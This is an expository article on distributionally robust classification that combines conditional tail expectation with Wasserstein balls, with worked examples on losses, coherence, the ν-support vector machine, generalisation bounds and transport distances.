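# Distributionally robust classification with conditional tail expectation and Wasserstein balls

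## Average loss and what it hides

Distributionally robust classification trains a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into classes, to perform tolerably under every probability distribution near the training data. Standard training, the source of most of the vocabulary, picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on a sample. Robust classification with conditional tail expectation and Wasserstein balls changes standard training in two ways. It replaces the average loss over all cases with the average over the worst share of them, for instance the worst 5%, and it computes that average under the least favourable distribution within a set distance of the data.

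### Scores, margins and losses

An input x is a list of numbers that describes a case, such as the pixel values of a scan or the word counts of an email. Its label y is the right answer. With two classes, we can write the labels as +1 and −1. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and predicts the sign of that score. The vector w holds one weight for each number in x, and the intercept b shifts the score.

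Multiplying the label by the score gives the signed margin, m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. If w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, the input (1, 1) has a score of 1.5, so its signed margin is 1.5 if the true label is +1 and −1.5 if it is −1. The signed margin has no fixed relation to distance, because doubling w and b doubles every signed margin without changing any prediction. Converting a margin to a distance requires dividing it by a norm of the weights.

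A loss measures how bad a prediction is. The zero-one loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise (a signed margin of exactly zero counts as an error), so its average is the error rate. People usually care about the error rate, but it is awkward to minimise. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, point out that the zero-one loss is discontinuous and therefore nonconvex. A small change to the weights typically changes no predictions, so the error rate stays flat, with no slope for an optimiser to follow, until a point crosses the boundary and the rate jumps.

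Training therefore uses a surrogate, a smoother stand-in for the zero-one loss. One common surrogate is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the signed margin. It is zero once the margin reaches 1 and rises by one for every unit of margin below that, so a point with m = 0.4 has a loss of 0.6 even though the classifier gets it right. Because the hinge loss is at least 1 on every error, its average can never fall below the error rate. The support vector machine, a classic linear classifier, minimises this average, usually with a penalty on the size of the weights. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2021) proves that replacing the error rate with a cautious approximation built from the tail expectation gives the unpenalised version.

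Cross-entropy is the other common surrogate, and the usual one for neural networks. It applies to classifiers that output a probability for each class. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, defines it as minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. For two classes and a linear score that the logistic function turns into a probability, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), which again decreases as the signed margin m increases.

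### Training on the average

The classifier with the lowest possible error rate predicts +1 whenever the probability of +1, given the input, is at least one half. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) observe in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* that nobody can implement this classifier, because nobody knows the distribution P from which inputs and labels come. People have only a training sample of N pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), which the theory treats as independent draws from P. The empirical distribution P̂_N puts probability 1/N on each of these pairs.

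Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses P̂_N as if it were P. Writing ℓ for the chosen loss as a function of the signed margin, ERM solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big).$$

*The Risk Quadrangle in Optimization* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "risk-neutral" for minimising average loss. A loss of 3 on one case adds as much to the average as a loss of 0.03 on each of a hundred cases, so minimising the average can produce a classifier that accepts large losses on a few cases to reduce small losses on many.

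The trade appears in a small example with ten equally likely points and two classifiers. Classifier C has a hinge loss of 0.3 on every point, while classifier D has a hinge loss of 0.1 on nine points and 1.5 on the tenth.

| | Hinge loss, nine points | Hinge loss, tenth point | Mean hinge loss | Mean cross-entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.403 | 0% |
| D | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.404 | 10% |

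ERM with the hinge loss selects D. C has a signed margin of 0.7 on all ten points and classifies them all correctly. D has a margin of 0.9 on nine points and −0.5 on the tenth, which it misclassifies. Compared with C, D's loss is 0.2 lower on each of the nine points, or 1.8 in total, and 1.2 higher on the tenth. ERM would still select D until its loss on the tenth point exceeded 2.1.

The choice of D is partly due to the surrogate, since the error rate would have picked C. Under cross-entropy the two classifiers are practically tied, with C ahead by about a thousandth. The example shows that two very different patterns of loss can produce nearly the same average, so that a detail like the choice of surrogate decides which classifier wins. It doesn't show that averaging always picks the worse one. Using the error rate instead isn't a general solution, because it counts a near miss and a gross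 mistake equally. And if the tenth point is mislabeled, D may well be the better classifier.

The same thing happens with groups of points, and a small group can have a large loss yet barely affect the average. Suppose 1% of a sample has a mean loss of 3 and the rest has a mean loss of 0.1. The overall mean is about 0.13, which looks low. *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (2026) says robust objectives are needed because a small average loss can coexist with large losses on rare or poorly represented groups, and it describes replacing the average with a tail measure as the standard mathematical response.

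### Two worries and one problem

Average loss has two separate problems. D illustrates the first, that a few cases can account for most of the loss. More data would not help, because if one in ten cases in the whole population resembled D's tenth point, an infinite sample would give the same two averages and ERM would make the same choice.

The second worry is that future data will differ from the sample, and this begins to bite even if the world holds perfectly still. For any classifier fixed in advance, the average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of the true average loss. But ERM does not fix a classifier in advance; it searches for whichever one has the lowest sample average. Imagine two classifiers that both have a true mean loss of 0.30, and a sample on which one of them happens to come out at 0.27 and the other at 0.33. ERM selects the first and reports 0.27. In symbols,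 with R(w) for the true mean loss and R̂(w) for its estimate from the sample (leaving out b),

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_w \hat R(w)\big]\ \le\ \min_w \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(w)\big]\ =\ \min_w R(w),$$

because the minimum on the left can adapt to the accidents of each sample. The selected classifier's true loss, meanwhile, can't be lower than the right-hand side. Kuhn and colleagues discuss this under the name "optimizer's curse", and call the gap between the loss in use and the loss in training the post-decision disappointment. On average it is positive.

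A more basic problem is that P̂_N gives zero probability to every input outside the sample, so ERM never evaluates the loss there, even if a mistake would be disastrous. Inputs can also change after training, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or somebody alters them on purpose. Ho-Nguyen and Wright start from the observation that a small, well-chosen perturbation can often flip a correct classification, and that in images the perturbation can be too small for a person to notice.

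A classifier that addresses one worry may not address the other. C spreads its loss evenly over the ten points, but all ten have a signed margin of only 0.7. If new data lower every signed margin by 0.8 under both classifiers, C gets all ten points wrong, while D still gets only one wrong. C looked safer on the sample, but judged by error rate it is more fragile under this particular change.

The conditional tail expectation (CTE) addresses the first worry by averaging only the worst fraction α of the losses. In the example, α = 0.1 selects a single point, so the CTE is 1.5 for D and 0.3 for C. As *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes, a large enough mass of high losses enters the tail whether they are scattered over many inputs or sit on one input that the classifier systematically mishandles. The Wasserstein ball addresses the second worry by including every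 distribution reachable from P̂_N by moving probability mass within a budget ε, and evaluating the classifier under the least favourable of them.

The combined problem is then to choose the weights and intercept that make the average of the worst fraction α of losses as small as possible, under whichever distribution in the ball makes that average largest:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathrm{CTE}_{\alpha}^{Q}\big[\ell\big(y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\big].$$

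Here W_p is the Wasserstein distance of order p, the superscript Q marks the distribution under which one computes the tail expectation, and "sup" can be read as "the largest value over". Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study this problem for a broad class of risk measures, with the tail expectation of the negative signed margin as one of their listed cases. In their ball the inputs may move but the labels may not, since changing a label has infinite cost. (Readers who go to the literature should watch the notation. Many papers, theirs included, attach the symbol α to the level where the tail starts, so that their 0.95 is a tail fraction of 0.05 here.)

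The problem has two parameters, α and ε. When α = 1, the "worst fraction" is the whole distribution, so the tail expectation is the ordinary mean. When ε = 0, the ball contains only P̂_N. With both settings, the problem reduces to ERM. With only α = 1, the objective is the worst-case average loss, as in the classification model of Kuhn and colleagues. With only ε = 0, it is the tail expectation on the training sample. Moving away from ERM requires someone to choose α and ε. The choice of α in particular expresses a preference about which losses matter, and that preference cannot come from data.

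### Where the parts come from

Risk measures began in financial engineering, where, as Royset recounts, banks and insurers needed to size their reserves against future losses. They later spread to operations research, engineering and machine learning, and the tail expectation acquired several names, including conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), expected shortfall and superquantile. In machine learning, Grechuk and colleagues credit the ν-support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 2000, with showing the value of objectives other than expected loss; it minimises a tail expectation of the negative signed margin. Distributionally robust optimisation is older. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work used only sets of distributions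 with given moments, as did early robust classifiers such as the minax probability machine of 2003, where *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) begins its account. Such sets contain very different distributions, including some that ample data would rule out, whereas a Wasserstein ball has a radius that one can shrink as data accumulate. Artzner and colleagues had already connected the two lines of work in finance in 1999, when they showed that any risk measure satisfying a short list of axioms, as the tail expectation does, equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions.

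## Conditional tail expectation: the average of the worst cases

Setting ε = 0 removes the Wasserstein ball and leaves a single change to standard training, the one in how losses are averaged. Let L be the loss of a fixed classifier on a randomly drawn case. Value-at-risk (VaR) marks where the worst cases begin. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the smallest threshold that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α:

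$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\inf\{t:\ P(L\le t)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

In the ten-point example with α = 0.2, classifier C has a hinge loss of 0.3 on every point, so its VaR is 0.3. D has a loss of 0.1 on nine points and 1.5 on the tenth. Since 0.1 covers nine of the ten points, D's VaR is 0.1. VaR therefore ranks D ahead of C, and would still do so if D's loss on the tenth point were 1,500, because VaR marks where the tail starts and doesn't depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

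The CTE takes the size of those losses into account. Rockafellar and Uryasev gave the standard formula in 2000:

$$\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha(L)=\min_{t}\Big\{t+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad (x)_+=\max(x,0).$$

This is the average of the worst cases. If we raise t slightly, the first term grows by the same amount, while the second shrinks by that amount times P(L > t)/α. Raising t therefore lowers the sum as long as more than a fraction α of the probability lies above t, so the minimum is at the VaR, where that fraction has fallen to α. With t at the VaR, the formula gives the threshold plus the average excess over it in the worst fraction α of cases.

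For D the best t is 0.1. Only the tenth point's loss exceeds this threshold, by 1.4 and with probability 0.1, so the CTE is 0.1 + 0.14/0.2 = 0.8, which is the mean of the two worst losses, 1.5 and 0.1. Other thresholds give larger values, such as 1.2 at t = 0 and 1.0 at t = 0.5. The CTE for C is 0.3, much lower than for D, even though C has the higher mean hinge loss (0.30 against 0.24).

The best t need not be unique. At α = 0.1, every t between 0.1 and 1.5 gives D the same CTE of 1.5. Malandii and Uryasev (2024) state in *Support Vector Regression* that, in general, the minimisers are all the quantiles at the given level, which form an interval. The VaR defined above is the left end of this interval.

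In training, the minimum over t can join the minimum over the weights:

$$\min_{w,b,t}\ t+\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_i-t\big)_+,$$

where ℓ_i is the loss on the i-th training point. The objective is again an average over training points, with one more number to learn, so the usual algorithms apply. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, run stochastic gradient descent on it, updating w and t together. A point whose loss is below t has no effect on the weights in that step, and a point above t counts 1/α times as much as it would in ordinary training. If the loss is convex in the weights, the CTE is too.

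### Ties and split probability

Many papers also define the CTE in words, as the expected loss given that the loss is in the tail, and the words differ. Soma and Yoshida condition on a loss at or above the VaR, as do Mulumudi and colleagues. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, condition on a loss greater than it. For a continuous loss distribution both agree with the formula. The zero-one loss is as far from continuous as a loss can be, and there they come apart. With α = 5%:

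| Error rate | VaR | Mean loss given L ≥ VaR | Mean loss given L > VaR | CTE by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 6% | 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |

With a 3% error rate, the worst 5% of cases consists of all the errors and another 2% of cases that the classifier gets right. Their average loss is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.6. But the correct cases form one block of probability, an atom, of 97% at the value zero, and only 2 of those 97 points belong in the tail. Conditioning on an event can't split an atom. "At or above" takes in the whole block and returns the plain error rate; "above" leaves the whole block out and returns 1. The formula takes just as much of the atom as it needs to fill the tail. (For zero-one loss, this makes the CTE the error rate divided by α, capped at 1.)

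Other losses have the same problem as the zero-one loss, because a training sample consists entirely of atoms, each of probability 1/N. At α = 0.2, conditioning D on a loss at or above 0.1 averages all ten points and gives 0.24, while conditioning on a loss above 0.1 gives 1.5. The correct value is 0.8. When αN is not a whole number, the formula counts a fraction of a point. At α = 0.25, it averages the worst two and a half points, which gives D a CTE of 0.66.

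The "at or above" version also jumps from 0.05 to 1 as the error rate passes 5%, which makes it awkward to minimise. Acerbi and Tasche warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2001) that with discontinuous losses a careless definition can lose coherence, the property that made the measure attractive. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the general case in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), partly to handle finite samples. The theorems of Soma and Yoshida and of Mhammedi and colleagues use the formula, so the loose wording does not affect them. Some authors reserve "tail conditional expectation" for the literal version, but here CTE always means the formula.

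### A worst case over weights

A second route to the same number starts from the average. Instead of weighting every training point by 1/N, let an adversary choose the weights, subject to a cap:

$$\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha=\max_{p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le p_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha N},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i=1.$$

Mhammedi and colleagues state this dual form for general distributions, where the cap becomes a limit of 1/α on the density relative to the original distribution. The adversary does best by putting the maximum weight on the worst point, then on the next worst, until the weights add up to 1. For D at α = 0.2 the cap is 0.5, so half the weight goes to the tenth point and half to one of the others, and the result is again 0.8. At α = 0.25 the cap is 0.4, so the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the third point counts as half a point in the average.

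At α = 1, the cap forces every weight to equal 1/N, which gives ERM again. Once α falls to 1/N or below (0.001 for a sample of 1,000), the cap no longer binds, and the adversary puts all the weight on the single worst point. Minimising the CTE then means minimising the maximum loss, which Grechuk and colleagues call potentially too conservative and therefore costly.

So the CTE is already a worst case over distributions, even without a Wasserstein ball. But its adversary can only reweight the training points, so it can't alter an input or put probability on a case outside the sample.

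### Coherence

Mulumudi and colleagues list the four properties that make a risk measure coherent, and the CTE has all of them. If one loss is always at least as large as another, its risk is also at least as large (monotonicity). Adding a constant to the loss adds the same constant to the risk, and multiplying the loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number. The risk of a sum of losses is at most the sum of their risks (subadditivity). Subadditivity follows directly from the dual form, because using one set of weights for the whole sum can't give a larger total than choosing the weights separately to maximize each part.

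VaR has the first three properties but lacks subadditivity. Suppose a hospital uses one classifier for scans and another for blood tests. Each makes an error on 4% of patients, with a loss of 1 per error, and the errors are independent. At α = 5%, the VaR of each loss is 0. But 7.84% of patients suffer at least one error, so the VaR of the total loss is 1, which exceeds the sum of the two VaRs. The CTE is 0.8 for each classifier and about 1.03 for the total, which is below the sum of 1.6. The literal "at or above" definition also violates subadditivity here, giving 0.04 for each classifier and 1.02 for the total. This is an example of the loss of coherence that Acerbi and Tasche describe.

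The CTE is convex because it is subadditive and scales with the loss, which helps in training. With a convex surrogate loss and a linear classifier, any local minimum of the CTE is also a global minimum, which is not guaranteed for VaR.

### The ν-support vector machine

In its original form, the objective of the ν-support vector machine doesn't look like a tail expectation. With m_i for the signed margin of the i-th point, the machine solves

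$$\min_{w,b,\rho\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2-\nu\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\rho-m_i)_+,$$

where ρ is a target margin, chosen along with the weights, and ν is a setting between 0 and 1. Write t = −ρ. The last two terms become

$$\nu\Big[t+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(-m_i-t)_+\Big],$$

and the minimum of the bracket over t is the CTE of the negative signed margin at tail fraction ν. (Requiring ρ ≥ 0 doesn't change the optimal value.) The machine thus minimises the average negative margin over the worst fraction ν of points, plus a penalty on the weights, so ν is the tail fraction α under another name.

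Takeda and Sugiyama present this reading in *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization* (2008). They also recall the usual interpretation of ν as roughly the fraction of support vectors, the training points that determine the classifier. This interpretation follows from the tail, because points outside it have no influence on the solution. Gotoh and Takeda had already reached a similar result from geometry in *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score* (2004). They applied the tail expectation to each point's Euclidean distance from the boundary, and proved their model equivalent to the ν-support vector machine for some parameter settings. Both papers appeared years before tail-based classification was combined with a Wasserstein ball.

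Unlike the hinge loss, the negative margin has no lower bound. Doubling w and b doubles every margin, so the weights must be limited, either by the penalty above or, in the version that Grechuk and colleagues give, by the constraint ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. This scaling also explains why, as Takeda and Sugiyama mention, ν can't take every value from 0 to 1 in the original machine. If ν is so small that every classifier has a positive CTE of the negative margin, shrinking w and b to zero always improves the objective, and the machine returns no classifier. According to Takeda and Sugiyama, a nonconvex extension removed the restriction on ν and generalised better in experiments.

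The same substitution works elsewhere in the family. Malandii and Uryasev use it to show that ν-support vector regression minimises a tail expectation of absolute prediction errors. The cap from the dual form appears explicitly in the one-class machine, which learns what normal data look like to flag anomalies. In the formulation that Gasteratos, Jacquier and colleagues (2025) give in *Novelty detection on path space*, the points' weights add up to 1 and none may exceed 1/(γN), where γ plays the role of α.

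### The statistical price

Only about αN observations carry information about the tail, or ten when N = 1,000 and α = 0.01. An average over ten observations has ten times the sampling error of an average over 1,000 with the same spread, and the threshold that selects those ten must also be estimated from the sample.

The estimate is also too low on average, even for a classifier fixed in advance, whereas the plain sample mean is unbiased in that case. This is because the minimizing t is fitted to each sample, just as ERM's weights are. For example, the classifier with a 3% error rate has a true CTE of 0.6 at α = 5%. In a sample of 20 cases, the tail is a single case, so the sample CTE is 1 if the sample contains an error and 0 otherwise. About 46% of samples contain an error, so the estimate averages about 0.46.

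A generalisation bound limits how far the true CTE of a trained classifier can exceed the sample CTE. The CTE formula averages (L − t)₊/α, which can be as large as 1/α for losses between 0 and 1. Standard inequalities scale with that range, so they give a crude bound of order 1/(α√N), as *Gen-DFL* (2025) explains. At N = 1,000 and α = 0.01 this is about 3.2, although the loss can't exceed 1. The guarantee that Soma and Yoshida prove for one pass of gradient descent behaves similarly. If the slope of the loss and the diameter of the set of allowed weights are both 1, it limits the excess CTE to 0.045 at α = 1 and to 6.3 at α = 0.01.

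This is more pessimistic than it needs to be. With t at the VaR, the quantity is zero for all but a fraction α of cases, so its variance is at most 1/α, which suggests an error of order 1/√(αN), or about 0.32 here. Mhammedi and colleagues prove a bound with this dependence. It applies to a randomised classifier, which draws its weights from a distribution learned from the data. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

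$$\mathrm{CTE}_\alpha\ \le\ \hat C+\sqrt{\frac{27\,\hat C K}{5\alpha N}}+2e\,\hat C+\frac{27K}{5\alpha N}.$$

The left side is the true CTE, averaged over classifiers drawn from the learned distribution, and Ĉ is the sample CTE of their average loss. The complexity term K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned distribution and one fixed before seeing the data, plus ln(J/δ), where J is log₂(N/α) rounded up. The small term e equals √(ln(J/δ)/(2αN)) + ln(J/δ)/(3αN). Apart from the logarithm, N enters only through αN. When Ĉ is small, the two middle terms are also small, so a classifier that does well on its worst training cases gets a tighter guarantee.

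For N = 1,000, α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, K is at least 6.5 and the last term alone is 3.5, so the bound is empty even for a classifier with no loss on the sample. At α = 0.2 the same term is 0.17, and reducing it to 0.1 at α = 0.01 takes about 37,000 observations. These figures are best cases because they assume a divergence of zero, which means that the classifier has learned nothing from training. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a sample of 1,000 at α = 0.01, though this doesn't show that the classifier is bad.

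Hinge loss and cross-entropy have no upper limit, so learning with them can require more data. Mulumudi and colleagues assume only that the average of L to the power 1 + λ is finite, for some λ between 0 and 1. The excess CTE of the trained classifier then shrinks like (1/α)N^(−λ/(1+λ)). With λ = 0.5, a hundred times more data reduces the error by a factor of less than five. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can avoid the factor 1/α without stronger assumptions. This is because enormous losses can occur with a probability far below α, and a sample may well contain none of them.

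A single extreme loss can have a large effect on the sample CTE. In a sample of 1,000 with α = 0.01, one case with a loss of 50 adds 0.05 to the mean but up to 5 to the CTE. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed losses, one observation can change which classifier has the lowest sample CTE, even if one classifier is clearly best in the population. The probability of this falls only polynomially as the sample grows. One remedy they analyse is to cap losses at a level that rises with the sample size N. This limits the influence of any one case but understates the extreme losses that the CTE is meant to measure.

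## The Wasserstein ball: which distributions count as plausible

A Wasserstein ball contains distributions made by changing the training points themselves, up to a limit on the total change, whereas the CTE only reweights the points. Setting that limit requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

### Transport plans

A transport plan π describes how to turn one distribution into another by listing how much probability mass moves from each point to each other point. Suppose a sample has two points with the same label, at 0 and 4, each with mass ½, and a second distribution has mass ½ at 1 and ½ at 4. One plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and leaves the mass at 4 in place, for an average distance of 0.5. Another plan moves the mass at 0 to 4 and the mass at 4 to 1, for an average of 3.5. No plan has a smaller average than the first, so the order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.5.

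For the general definition, write z = (x, y) for an input with its label and d(z, z′) for the distance between two such pairs. Then

$$W_p(Q,\hat P_N)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where π ranges over all plans that turn P̂_N into Q. The p-th root converts the cost back into units of distance. The ball of radius ε is the set of all Q with W_p(Q, P̂_N) ≤ ε. Every member comes from splitting each training point's mass of 1/N into pieces and sending the pieces somewhere. The pieces can be as small as one likes, so, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, even a tiny ball contains continuous distributions, which smear each point over its neighbourhood.

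Besides ε, which a later section covers, the user must choose a norm on inputs, a penalty for changing a label, and the order p.

### Distance between inputs

The Wasserstein distance depends on the units of each feature. A rise in blood glucose of 1 mmol/L is a rise of about 18 mg/dL, so switching from mmol/L to mg/dL makes the same change count as about 18 times as large. People often divide each feature by its standard deviation to avoid this. That removes the units, but it also treats an error of one standard deviation in age the same as one in glucose, although age is rarely recorded wrongly in hospital data. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) counts it as a strength that the radius is expressed in the geometry of the data space, since it can then represent feature perturbations or a shift between domains. But this also means that a radius such as ε = 0.1 can't be interpreted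 until someone has chosen that geometry.

The norm determines which combinations of changes are cheap. Changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each costs 10 if we add up the absolute changes, 1 in the Euclidean norm, and 0.1 if only the largest change counts. For a linear classifier, the dual norm ‖w‖* converts such distances into changes of score:

$$\|w\|_*=\max\{w\cdot\delta:\ \|\delta\|\le 1\}.$$

For w = (2, −1), the dual norm of w is 2 if distances between inputs are measured in the sum norm, about 2.24 in the Euclidean norm and 3 in the maximum norm. Moving an input by 0.1 can therefore change the score by at most 0.2, about 0.22 or 0.3, respectively.

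A small change to a data point can produce an impossible input, such as a negative glucose reading or a pixel intensity outside its known range. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, exclude such inputs by restricting the ball to distributions over a set of possible values.

### The price of a label

Ibrahim, Rozas and Gebraeel (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Multiclass Support Vector Machine*, use a distance with separate terms for the input and the label:

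$$d(z,z')=\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The parameter κ is the distance between two cases with identical inputs and different labels. If only the labels change, the ball allows up to a fraction (ε/κ)^p of them to flip. With ε = 0.1 and κ = 2, that is 5% of labels at p = 1 and 0.25% at p = 2. At p = ∞, all labels can flip if κ is at most ε, and otherwise none can.

At α = 0.05, a flip rate of 5% is enough to fill the entire tail. The adversary can flip the labels of the cases that the classifier gets right with the most confidence. These cases then have the largest losses, so the worst-case CTE may mostly measure the effect of flipped labels. Anyone who combines a finite κ with a small α should check for this.

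Setting κ to infinity fixes the labels and therefore the class proportions. If 5% of the training patients have a disease, 5% have it under every distribution in the ball, and a clinic where 10% of patients have it lies outside the ball at any radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this model counterintuitive because it assumes no uncertainty about labels. They also show that ordinary penalties on the size of the weights correspond to it. Ibrahim and colleagues report that their machine, with finite κ, often beat its regularised counterpart on real datasets, and they attribute this to allowing for uncertain labels. Fixed labels make more sense for attacks that alter an image without changing what it shows, which is the setting of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025).

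### The order p

Moving a fraction m of the input mass by a distance D gives a p-Wasserstein distance of m^(1/p)·D, provided that no more efficient transport plan produces the same distribution. Moving 1% of the mass by 10 units therefore gives a distance of 0.01^(1/p)·10, and moving all of it by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1.

| | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mass moves by 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
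| All of the mass moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With ε = 0.1, the order-1 ball contains both changes, while the order-2 and order-∞ balls contain only the small, widespread one. The order-2 ball allows large changes only if they are much rarer, with at most 0.01% of the mass moving by 10 units, and the order-∞ ball allows no mass to move that far. Raising p at a fixed ε never adds a distribution to the ball.

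The adversary can move a fraction α of cases by ε/α^(1/p) each if it uses the whole budget ε on them, and this distance matters for the tail. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the distance is 2 units at p = 1, about 0.45 at p = 2 and 0.1 at p = ∞, so the same ε allows very different shifts depending on p.

The order-1 ball does not limit how far mass can move. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a mass of 1/n moves a distance of εn, which gives a Wasserstein distance of ε for every n. With a radius of 0.1, one millionth of the mass can therefore move 100,000 units. If the loss grows by 1 per unit of distance, this raises the average loss by 0.1, the same as moving all the mass by 0.1. An order-1 worst case may therefore depend on implausibly remote inputs. At p = 2 and the same radius, that millionth can move only 100 units, which raises the average loss by 0.0001.

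High orders have the opposite drawback, because an order-p ball contains only distributions whose p-th moment is finite (Li and Mao, 2022, *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*). If an input such as the amount of a bank transfer has a finite mean but infinite variance, the true distribution is infinitely far from any sample when p is 2 or more, so no ball of finite radius around the sample contains it.

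Their remedy is to summarise the distances in a transport plan by a tail expectation instead of a p-th power average. Writing β for the tail fraction of distances, to keep it apart from the α applied to losses, they define

$$W_{\mathrm{CTE},\beta}(Q,\hat P_N)=\inf_\pi\ \mathrm{CTE}_\beta\big[d(z,z')\big].$$

At β = 1 this is the order-1 distance, and as β falls to zero it approaches the order-∞ distance. At β = 0.05, moving 1% of the mass by 10 gives a distance of 2, while moving all of it by 0.1 still gives a distance of 0.1. Any distribution with a finite mean is at a finite distance, so even for small β the ball contains heavy-tailed distributions, though most of their mass has to stay close to the sample.

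### Order infinity and adversarial training

At p = ∞, the distance between two distributions is the smallest possible value of the longest move in a plan. A radius of ε therefore means that no piece of mass moves further than ε. With fixed labels, the worst-case average loss splits into a separate problem for each training point:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i),$$

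where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on input x with label y. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. In one direction, moving every point to its own worst position within ε produces a distribution in the ball. In the other, each piece of mass in any member of the ball started within ε of where it is now, so its loss can't exceed the maximum near its starting point.

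Standard adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, where the adversary perturbs each input within a fixed limit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes this adversary from one who shifts the whole test distribution within a Wasserstein ball. The two are equivalent at p = ∞. At finite p the second is at least as strong, since it can perturb points that are hard to attack less and others more. Le and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that finite p lets the size of the perturbation vary across inputs.

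Because the CTE is monotone, the worst-case CTE at p = ∞ is the ordinary CTE of the N locally worst losses.

### Balls that only reweight

A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes and ignores how close different outcomes are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from the sample is Σ qᵢ log(N qᵢ) if Q puts weights qᵢ on the N training points, and infinite if Q puts any mass elsewhere. A KL ball thus contains only reweighted versions of the sample. Some divergences do allow unseen inputs, such as total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event and stays finite for such inputs. Kuhn and colleagues mention that most of the literature adds a restriction to exclude them.

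Three changes show how the balls differ. In the first, every sensor reading shifts by 0.1, to values not in the sample. In the second, 1% of the probability mass moves by 10 units to new inputs. In the third, a subgroup that lies 20 units from everyone else grows from 1% to 10% of cases, with the same mix of labels throughout.

| | Wasserstein, p = 1 | Wasserstein, p = ∞ | Total variation (unrestricted) | KL |
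|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor shift | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | infinite |
| New inputs | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | infinite |
| Growing subgroup | 1.8 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Sensor noise produces a distribution that is close to the original under both Wasserstein distances, but no KL ball of finite radius contains it. Its total variation distance from the original is 1, the maximum, so a total variation ball large enough to contain it contains every distribution. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) states more generally that a divergence ball around a sample contains no continuous distribution below a threshold radius, and all distributions from that radius upwards. Total variation balls can include distributions with new inputs, but the distance is the same whether an input moves 10 units or 10,000.

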